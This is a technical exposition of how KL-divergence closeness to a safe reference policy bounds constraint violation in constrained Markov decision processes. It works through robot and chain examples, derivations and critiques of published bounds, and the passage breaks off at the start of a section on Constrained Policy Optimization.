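# Constraint-violation bounds for learned policies in constrained Markov decision processes, and the role of KL divergence from a safe reference policy

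## Cost limits, safe policies and distances between policies

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to earn reward and must keep one or more expected total costs below fixed limits. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, use CMDPs to state safety requirements. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver quickly while rarely entering an area where people work. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

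An agent that is still learning does not know how its environment responds, so it cannot calculate the cost of a new policy before trying it. One remedy is to start from a policy that already meets the cost limit and stay close to it, since policies that nearly always choose the same actions should have similar costs. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and several theorems use it to bound the extra cost. Whether such a bound guarantees that the first policies a learner runs are safe depends on the states in which one compares the two policies and on how one defines "safe".

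### The model and a small example

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states and a reward for each step. A policy $\pi$ gives, for every state, a probability for each action. The constrained version adds cost functions and limits. With a single cost function $C$, the cost return of a policy, in the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is

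$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,C(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory, one run of states and actions under $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later costs: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. A policy is feasible when $J_C(\pi)\le d$, where $d$ is the cost limit. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ earns the highest reward among the feasible ones.

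Suppose a robot is either in an aisle or in an unsafe zone beside it. From the aisle, it can go around the zone or take a shortcut into it. From the zone, it can leave or stay. Each step has a cost of 1 in the zone and 0 in the aisle. Each shortcut earns a reward of 1 because it saves time. The robot starts in the aisle, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the cost limit $d$ is 1.3.

A cautious policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 and, if inside the zone, lingers with probability 0.1. At every step after the start it has a 0.1 probability of being in the zone, so its cost return is $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.9$. This policy can serve as the safe reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The gap between the limit and its cost return is the safety margin, $\xi = d - J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.4$. No policy in this example can have a cost return above 9, so an upper bound of 12 on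 a learner's cost return would be vacuous, meaning that it is true but tells us nothing about the learner.

A cost limit often forces the best policy to randomise. Always going round the zone gives zero cost and zero reward, while always taking the shortcut and leaving at once gives a cost of about 4.7. The best feasible policy takes the shortcut about one time in six and leaves the zone at once. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that a CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, because the backward, state-by-state reasoning that solves an ordinary decision process can fail under a constraint. The randomness can stay small, though. A theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint, so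 it only needs to randomise between two actions in the aisle.

The discounted state distribution records where a policy spends its time, with early steps weighted more heavily:

$$d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

(The superscript distinguishes it from the limit $d$.) The weights sum to 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ puts a total weight of 0.09 on the zone. Multiplying by the cost of 1 and dividing by $1-\gamma$ recovers the cost return of 0.9. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the distribution with the factor $1-\gamma$ but then writes the return without dividing by it, an error that would make the robot's cost ten times too small.

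### From the cost of an action to the cost of a policy

The value $V_C^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of following $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The Q-value $Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The cost advantage, $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)-V_C^{\pi}(s)$, is how much more the action costs than the policy's average action in that state, so a positive advantage is undesirable. Under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the zone has value 1.9. Lingering raises the expected cost to 2.71, an advantage of 0.81, and leaving lowers it to 1.81, an advantage of −0.09.

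An identity that researchers call the performance difference lemma connects these single-action figures to whole policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rewards, and it holds for costs without change:

$$J_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\sum_{s}\frac{d^{\pi'}(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_{a}\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The extra cost of the new policy $\pi'$ is exactly the old policy's cost advantage, averaged over the states $\pi'$ visits and the actions it chooses there, divided by $1-\gamma$. The proof follows $\pi'$ along its trajectory and, at each step, adds and subtracts the old policy's value of the current state. Each step then contributes the cost just incurred, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one, with both values under the old policy. On average, this contribution is the cost advantage.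 The only term left over is the old policy's value at the start, which is $J_C(\pi)$.

Suppose a learner's policy $\pi'$ matches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the aisle but lingers half the time when it is in the zone. Its average cost advantage is 0 in the aisle and $0.5\times0.81-0.5\times0.09=0.36$ in the zone. The zone's weight rises from 0.09 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 0.141 under $\pi'$. The lemma gives an extra cost of $10\times0.141\times0.36\approx0.51$, so the learner's cost return is 1.41 and its constraint violation, the excess over the limit, is 0.11.

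An engineer who has only watched $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ run does not know the figure 0.141. Using 0.09 instead gives an extra cost of 0.32 and a total of 1.22, which is under the limit even though the policy actually breaks the constraint. Kakade and Langford called this problem a "measure mismatch" because the exact comparison needs the states the new policy visits, while the available data come from the old policy. Achiam and colleagues note that the estimate is correct to first order for policies near the old one, and their bounds cover the remaining error by adding a penalty that grows with the distance between the policies.

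### Measuring the distance

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. For two policies in one state it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. KL divergence is an average log ratio:

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence generally changes when the two policies are swapped. In the zone, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves with probability 0.9 and lingers with probability 0.1, while the learner does each with probability 0.5. The TV distance is 0.4. The KL divergence of the learner from the reference is 0.51 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), and the KL divergence of the reference from the learner is 0.37 nats.

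Algorithms usually limit KL, while the proofs of cost bounds run through TV. Pinsker's inequality joins the two:

$$D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]}.$$

TV distance is symmetric, so the inequality works with either direction of KL. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to replace one direction with the other without weakening a guarantee. For the robot, the two directions give upper bounds on TV distance of 0.51 and 0.43, both above the true value of 0.4.

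Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012) point out in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls* that TV distance does not, in general, bound KL divergence from above. If the reference never lingers and the learner lingers one time in a thousand, the TV distance is 0.001, but the KL divergence of learner from reference is infinite, while the reverse divergence is finite and tiny. This matters for CMDPs because optimal policies randomise. A reference that always goes round the zone is perfectly safe, but the optimal policy sometimes takes the shortcut, so $D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is infinite.

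Pinsker's inequality also stops being informative when KL is large. Above 2 nats, its bound on TV distance exceeds 1, the maximum possible value. A policy that always lingers is 2.3 nats from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the zone. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{KL}}}$, never gives a bound above 1, and *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) gives about 1.594 nats as the point above which it is tighter than Pinsker's. For the policy that always lingers, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.95 and the true distance is 0.9.

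Each of these figures compares the policies in a single state. Comparing whole policies requires combining the figures across states, and the result depends on how they are combined. The robot's learner and reference agree in the aisle and differ by 0.51 nats in the zone. The KL divergence is 0.046 nats averaged over the reference's states, 0.072 averaged over the learner's, and 0.51 at its maximum. An average KL figure is therefore incomplete without its direction and the states it was averaged over. Published algorithms differ in both direction and how they combine states. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the maximum over all states, while the practical algorithm averages over the old policy's states and takes KL from the old policy to the new. Achiam and colleagues also average over the old policy's states but take KL in the opposite direction.

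Averaging over states also loosens the bound. Achiam and colleagues bound the average TV distance in terms of the average KL divergence by combining Pinsker's inequality with Jensen's, by which an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. (*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) does the same with the KL divergence in the opposite direction.) The robot's average TV distance over the reference's states is 0.036, but the combined inequality gives 0.15, more than four times as much. Most of that gap comes from Jensen's inequality, which is loosest when two policies agree almost everywhere and differ in a rarely visited state. This is a drawback for safety because a good reference policy rarely visits the dangerous states.

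### What a "safe" guarantee can cover

The limit in a CMDP applies to an expected cost, so safety guarantees in different papers can mean quite different things for a learner that runs policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in turn.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of one policy | $J_C(\pi)\le d$ |
| Cost of one realised trajectory | $P\big(\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\le d\big)\ge 1-\delta$ |
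| Average over training | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$ is at most a small number |
| Sum of positive violations | $\sum_k \max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$ grows more slowly than $K$ |
| Every policy during learning | $P\big(J_C(\pi_k)\le d \text{ for all } k\big)\ge 1-\delta$ |

A bound derived from KL closeness to a reference policy applies to a policy's expected cost, and single episodes can be far worse. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a policy with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. The paper also evaluates five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also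 exceeded the limit on mean cost, so the more telling result is for Constrained Policy Optimization on the easiest task. Its mean cost was 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That result rests on three training runs.

A requirement on realised trajectories must be added to the problem separately. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a chance constraint of the form in the second row, where $\delta$ is the share of trajectories that may exceed the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues list stricter and looser constraints, including a cap on the cost of every step and a cap on the probability of ever reaching a failure state.

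The remaining rows concern the learning process. In an average over training, episodes below the cost limit offset episodes above it. If the robot alternates between a policy with cost return 0 and one with 2.6, its average is exactly the limit of 1.3, even though every second policy has twice the allowed cost. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellation", and Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) cite earlier experiments in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* in which learners did oscillate in this way. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a bound on the average supports a safety guarantee for the final mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random, but not for the learning process itself.

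Adding up only the positive violations stops episodes below the limit from cancelling those above it. After 100 episodes the alternating robot has a signed total of 0 and a positive total of 65. In 2020 Efroni and colleagues bounded the positive sum for algorithms that solve a full planning problem in each episode. For primal-dual algorithms, which need less computation and adjust a penalty on cost as they learn, they could bound only the signed sum. Müller and colleagues later developed a primal-dual algorithm whose positive sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Such a bound still allows frequent violations early in learning. A learner whose violations total $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes could, over 10,000 episodes, exceed the limit by 1 in each of the first 100 and never again.

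Only the last row covers those first episodes. The algorithm OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), has a guarantee of this type, and so does the method of Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. These guarantees hold with high probability over the data the learner collects. Even when they hold, each policy meets the limit only in expectation, so a single run can still exceed it. The labels "hard" and "soft" don't reliably distinguish the guarantees, because papers use them differently. Yu and colleagues call the sum of positive violations "hard" constraint violation, while *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) uses the same sum for "soft" constraints and keeps "hard" for limits that hold in every round.

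To stay safe from the first episode, an agent needs prior knowledge of a safe policy, because otherwise it cannot tell a safe first action from an unsafe one. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and that it knows this cost. Vignola and colleagues assume that some policy stays below the limit by a fixed margin under every model of the environment consistent with the agent's prior knowledge.

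## The basic bound from closeness to a safe policy and to an optimal policy

An agent that starts with a known safe policy still has to depart from it to earn more reward. If every single-step cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the cost return of any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}},$$

where $\bar D$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the discounted state distribution of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An engineer can estimate $\bar D$ before running $\pi$ at all, because the estimate needs only recorded runs of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the action probabilities of both policies.

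### Deriving the bound

The proof applies the performance difference lemma with the two policies in swapped roles, so that the average runs over the reference's states and the advantages belong to the new policy:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\;a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Since an advantage is a Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state, flipping the sign gives

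$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

The sum in brackets is the extra cost of choosing one action from $\pi$ instead of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. No Q-value is below 0 or above $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the cost of paying $c_{\max}$ at every step forever. At worst, the new policy moves probability from an action with the lowest possible Q-value to one with the highest, and the amount it moves is the TV distance. Therefore

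$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s]\big].$$

The factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front of the average is the discounted number of steps at which the policies can disagree, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The second factor, inside the Q-value, is the discounted number of steps over which a single disagreement can keep causing costs. Their product covers the worst case, in which the policies can disagree at every step and each disagreement causes costs forever.

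Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV distance in each state by a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, and Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root, which completes the proof. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the same two steps to bound the violation after a single policy update.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's recorded behaviour, proved equivalent bounds for lost reward. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same constant as above, written as $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$. The two terms come from a different proof, which separates the effect of the changed actions from the effect of the changed states they lead to. For the changed states, Achiam and colleagues prove that the TV distance between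 the policies' state distributions is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average TV distance between their action distributions. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) has a constant twice as large because it allows rewards to range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$.

A bound that shows only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ can still grow quadratically with the horizon. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, prove such a bound on lost reward, in which the factor is multiplied by the largest advantage of any action. That advantage can be as large as the greatest reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. Their theorem also uses the maximum KL divergence over all states. This maximum is impractical to control, so their algorithm uses an average over recorded states, which they describe as an approximation. The step of their proof just before the maximum already holds for an average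 over the states of the policy that produced the data, so using an average does little to weaken the theoretical guarantee.

### Which direction of KL, and over which states

Because TV distance is symmetric, the bound can use either direction of KL divergence. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the divergence of the expert from the learner, and *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* uses the reverse. An engineer can compute both and keep the smaller. This helps most when the learner sometimes takes an action that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never takes, because one direction is then infinite.

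The bound also holds, with the same constant, when the average is taken over the learner's states instead of the reference's. The proof is the same, with the policies in their original roles. But only the average over the reference's states is available before the learner acts, so that version is the useful one for deciding whether to run a new policy.

### How close is close enough

The bound rules out a violation when the added term is no larger than the safety margin $\xi$. Solving for the KL divergence gives the no-violation condition

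$$\bar D\;\le\;\frac{2\,\xi^2(1-\gamma)^4}{c_{\max}^2}.$$

For the robot, with $\xi=0.4$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the condition allows $3.2\times10^{-5}$ nats. Suppose the learner copies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the aisle and changes only how often it lingers in the unsafe zone. The condition then permits it to linger with probability up to about 10.8%, barely more than the reference's 10%. Using the TV bound directly raises the permitted probability to 14.4%. The robot actually stays within its cost limit until this probability reaches about 44%.

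The learner that lingers half the time has an average divergence of 0.046 nats, far outside the permitted range. The added term is then about 15, so the bound is vacuous even though the true violation is only 0.11.

The fourth power of $1-\gamma$ looks severe partly because of units. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, cost returns grow, so a margin of 1 becomes a smaller share of the largest possible cost return. The table sets $c_{\max}=1$ and separates this effect of units from the rest.

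| $\gamma$ | Greatest possible cost return | KL allowed, margin of 1 | KL allowed, margin of a tenth of the greatest cost | KL above which the bound is vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |

Even when the margin is a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost, the allowed KL divergence shrinks a hundredfold each time the horizon grows tenfold. If that fraction is a tenth, the corresponding limit on TV distance lets the learner differ from the reference in about one action every ten horizons, where a horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

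Learning algorithms usually take much larger steps than these. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats per policy update. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, a divergence of 0.01 nats from the safe policy gives an added term of about 707, seven times the greatest cost any policy could incur.

The bound does not depend on how long the agent has been learning. A learner that begins as an exact copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ has a divergence of zero, so its first policy is as safe as the reference. The guarantee weakens as the learner's policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and ends once the divergence exceeds the allowance, unless someone verifies a new safe policy to use as the reference.

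### Adding the optimal policy

Some analyses instead measure the learner's distance from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, or measure both policies from the safe one. The sum of two KL divergences through an intermediate policy does not bound the direct divergence, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. Suppose three policies linger with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.020 nats from the first to the second and 0.023 from the second to the third, a total of 0.043, but it is 0.087 from the first directly to the third.

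TV distances do obey the triangle inequality:

$$D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s]\;\le\;D_{TV}(\pi,\pi^*)[s]+D_{TV}(\pi^*,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s].$$

So the derivation converts each KL divergence to a TV distance before adding. Let $D_1$ be the divergence between the learner and $\pi^*$, and $D_2$ the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Applying the basic bound to each pair and adding the results gives

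$$J_C(\pi)\;\le\;J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{D_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{D_2}{2}}\right).$$

Subtracting the limit $d$ shows that the violation is at most the added term minus the margin $\xi$, or zero if the margin is larger. There is also a shorter argument without the safe policy: $\pi^*$ satisfies $J_C(\pi^*)\le d$ by definition, so the violation is at most $\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D_1/2}$. This bound involves only one distance, but it does not account for the safety margin.

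In an example with $c_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 2 and the safe policy has a cost return of 1. If the learned policy is $2\times10^{-4}$ nats from $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is $5\times10^{-5}$ nats from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the bound adds costs of 1 and 0.5, respectively.

| What is known | Bound on cost return | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learner near $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $1+1+0.5=2.5$ | 0.5 |
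| Learner near $\pi^*$ only | $2+1=3$ | 1 |
| Learner within $2\times10^{-4}$ nats of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $1+1=2$ | 0 |

In this example, the bound through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is tighter than the bound through $\pi^*$ alone only because $\pi^*$ leaves part of the cost limit unused. The cost return of $\pi^*$ cannot exceed 1.5 because $\pi^*$ is so close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\pi^*$ used the whole limit, its cost return would exceed that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by exactly $\xi$. The term added for the step between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*$ is an upper bound on this difference, so it would be at least $\xi$ and would cancel the benefit of the margin.

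An optimal policy whose cost is strictly below the limit is also optimal without the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how a finite CMDP with a known model becomes a linear programme, in which reward and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If some unsafe policy had a higher reward than $\pi^*$, mixing a small share of it into $\pi^*$ would raise the reward while keeping the cost within the limit, contradicting the optimality of $\pi^*$. The two-distance bound therefore improves on the one-distance bound only in problems where $\pi^*$ is optimal even without the limit.

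The robot's limit does change its optimal policy, which reaches the cost limit of 1.3 and is about 0.03 nats from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The bound therefore allows a cost difference of 12.6, while the true difference is 0.4. A bound that goes through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then far looser than one that uses only $J_C(\pi^*)\le d$.

The two guarantees also apply at different stages of learning. A learner can start as a copy of a safe policy, but it cannot start near $\pi^*$ because it has not yet found $\pi^*$. A guarantee that depends on closeness to $\pi^*$ therefore usually applies only once learning has nearly succeeded.

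### Published bounds that use two distances

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting. They first train a generative model to imitate the low-cost actions in the data, which gives a safe policy $\pi_s$. They then train a learner to earn more reward while choosing among actions that this model is likely to produce. They assume that the learner is within $\varepsilon_1'$ nats of $\pi_s$ and that $\pi_s$ is within $\varepsilon_2'$ nats of $\pi^*$. Their theorem bounds the violation by

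$$\frac{2\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_1'}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_2'}{2}}\right).$$

The factor of 2 is unnecessary for costs that are never negative. The more important weakness is that the proof ignores the safe policy's margin, because it goes from the learner through $\pi_s$ to $\pi^*$ and then uses only the fact that $\pi^*$ meets the limit. Koirala and colleagues define $\pi_s$ as the policy with the lowest expected cost, so ideally its margin is as large as any policy's. If the learner is within $\varepsilon_1'$ nats of $\pi_s$ in every state, the basic bound applies directly and needs no assumption about $\pi^*$. With $\varepsilon_1'=2\times10^{-4}$, $\varepsilon_2'=5\times10^{-5}$ and the other figures from the example above, their formula allows a violation of 3, while the direct bound allows none. Their separate result on reward still needs the assumption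 about $\pi^*$.

That assumption is also stronger than it looks, because it bounds $D_{KL}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is infinite if $\pi_s$ ever takes an action that $\pi^*$ rules out. Optimal policies need little randomness, so they often rule out many actions. In the robot example, the optimal policy never lingers in the zone but the cautious policy sometimes does, so this KL divergence is infinite. The KL divergence in the reverse direction is finite and would work equally well in the proof.

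Koirala and colleagues remark that violations may occur "particularly at the early phase of learning", but their theorem assumes the learned policy is close to $\pi_s$ and does not show when training achieves this. They also argue that the gap to $\pi^*$ shrinks as the dataset grows. To show this, they replace an average over the optimal policy's states with an average over the dataset's states, and justify the replacement by saying that the ratio of the two state distributions averages to 1. This is not sufficient, because if the learner and $\pi^*$ differ only in states that are ten times as frequent under $\pi^*$ as in the dataset, the first average is ten times the second.

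The reward-seeking learner's average cost stayed below the limit in all 28 simulated tasks, which included driving and robot movement. The main results report costs and rewards but not KL divergences, so they support the method without testing the bound.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) give an earlier bound of this type in *OASIS*. Their method generates a synthetic dataset meant to resemble the optimal policy's behaviour, then trains an ordinary offline learner on it. They bound the violation by adding three gaps: between the generated states and those of $\pi^*$, between the generated actions and those of $\pi^*$, and between the learned policy and the policy implied by the generated data. Like Koirala and colleagues, they convert each KL assumption to TV distance and rely on $\pi^*$ meeting the limit.

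### An optimum that ignores the cost limit

The bounds based on closeness to $\pi^*$ all require $\pi^*$ to be the best policy within the cost limit. If $\pi^*$ is instead the policy with the highest reward regardless of cost, $J_C(\pi^*)$ can be anything up to $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so closeness to it does not by itself guarantee a small constraint violation.

The basic bound holds in both directions, so a learner close to a policy with a high cost return cannot have a much lower one, and closeness can guarantee a violation. The robot earns the most reward by always taking the shortcut and leaving the zone at once, and this policy has a cost return of about 4.7. Any learner within $2\times10^{-4}$ nats of it has a cost return of at least 3.7, which exceeds the limit of 1.3 by at least 2.4.

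Experiments show the same problem. Achiam and colleagues trained agents with an algorithm that ignores the cost limit, and the resulting high-reward behaviour exceeded the limit in their test environments. Yao and colleagues studied "tempting" datasets, which come from policies with higher reward and higher cost than the best safe policy. Plain imitation of this data produced average costs between 1.5 and 3.5 times the limit on six simulated robot tasks.

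The BCQ-Lag algorithm penalises cost while keeping the learner close to its data. Trained on the tempting data, it had average costs between 2.0 and 5.2 times the limit. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the term that pulls the learner towards the unsafe policy behind the data. They then trained the same algorithm on their reshaped datasets, which changed the behaviour the learner was kept close to, and average costs fell to between 0.02 and 0.89 times the limit. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some of the spreads are wide, but the improvement appeared in all six tasks.

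### How loose the bound is

A chain with two states shows which parts of the bound are loose. In the good state, a normal action keeps the agent where it is at no cost, and a bad action sends it to a second state, where it pays a cost of 1 at every step and can never leave. The reference always takes the normal action and has a cost return of 0. The learner takes the bad action with probability 0.001. With $\gamma=0.99$, its cost return is

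$$\frac{\gamma\times0.001}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma\times0.001)}\approx9.0.$$

The average TV distance is 0.001, so the TV bound is $0.001/(0.01)^2=10$. The true cost is 90% of the bound, so no general bound in terms of average TV distance could remove either factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A learner that errs once in a thousand steps can incur about a tenth of the greatest possible cost, because it has about a hundred chances within the horizon to fall into a state it can never leave.

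This example also shows a gap in the bound from Yao and colleagues. Their first inequality compares the optimal policy's states with the states in the dataset, but it should use the states that the learner visits. Suppose the data come from an optimal policy that never takes the bad action. The two state distributions are then identical, and the inequality allows an extra cost of only 0.2, while the true extra cost is 9. The inequality holds only if we also assume that the learner visits the same states as its data. Koirala and colleagues avoid this assumption by bounding the shift in the learner's state distribution.

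Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound far more than the horizon factors do. The divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.001 nats, and the reverse divergence $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is infinite. The basic bound is therefore $10^4\times\sqrt{0.0005}\approx224$, which exceeds the greatest possible cost of about 100. Pinsker's inequality is accurate when two policies differ slightly in how they divide probability between common actions, because KL divergence is then about twice the square of the TV distance. When the difference lies in an action that the reference never takes, as here, KL divergence is roughly equal to TV distance, so Pinsker's inequality bounds a TV distance of about 0.001 by 0.022.

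Xu, Li and Yu (2020) conclude in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Their example, which has a starting state and two absorbing states, supports this conclusion for TV distance. But their theorem uses KL divergence, for which a standard argument gives a smaller factor.

The argument applies Pinsker's inequality to whole trajectories instead of single states. Both policies face the same environment, so the KL divergence between their trajectories up to step $t$ is simply the sum of the expected divergences between their actions at each step so far:

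$$K_t=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\mathbb{E}_{s_k\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)[s_k]\big].$$

The expected cost at step $t$ can then differ by at most $c_{\max}\sqrt{K_t/2}$. Summing over steps with their discounts, and using Jensen's inequality to move that sum inside the square root, gives

$$J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K_t}{2}}\;\le\;\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar D}{2}}.$$

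The exponent falls from 2 to 3/2, and the no-violation condition relaxes to $\bar D\le 2\xi^2(1-\gamma)^3/c_{\max}^2$. That allows ten times as much KL divergence at $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred times as much at $\gamma=0.99$. The bound of 707 for a divergence of 0.01 nats becomes 71, which is still large but no longer vacuous on its own. This version is stricter about how the divergence is measured, since it requires either the divergence of the reference from the learner averaged over the reference's states, or the divergence of the learner from the reference averaged over the learner's states.

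The table compares the bounds on extra cost for the chain and for the robot that lingers half the time. Both KL rows use the divergence of the reference from the learner.

| | Two-state chain | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| True extra cost | 9.0 | 0.51 |
| TV bound | 10 | 3.6 |
| KL bound, whole trajectories | 22 | 4.1 |
| KL bound, state by state | 224 | 12.9 |
| Greatest possible cost return | 99 | 9 |

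For the robot, even the TV bound is seven times too large, because the robot recovers quickly from its mistakes. Lingering instead of leaving adds about 1.4 to the learner's expected future cost, while the bound allows for 10, the cost of staying in the zone forever. An engineer who knows that the agent can always recover quickly could replace $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in the proof with a smaller limit on the difference between Q-values. But that limit has to hold for the new policy, and data from the reference policy alone cannot establish it.

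## Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound for each update

A bound tied to one fixed safe policy becomes useless once the learner has moved far from that policy. Achiam and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance from the learner's previous policy. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), runs the current policy $\pi_k$, estimates its cost return, chooses a nearby policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that should earn more reward, and repeats. Their theorem bounds the cost return after every update, and the bound keeps the same form throughout training. But it allows some constraint violation at each update, and with the usual settings the allowed violation can exceed the most that any policy could incur.

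### The bound and the update

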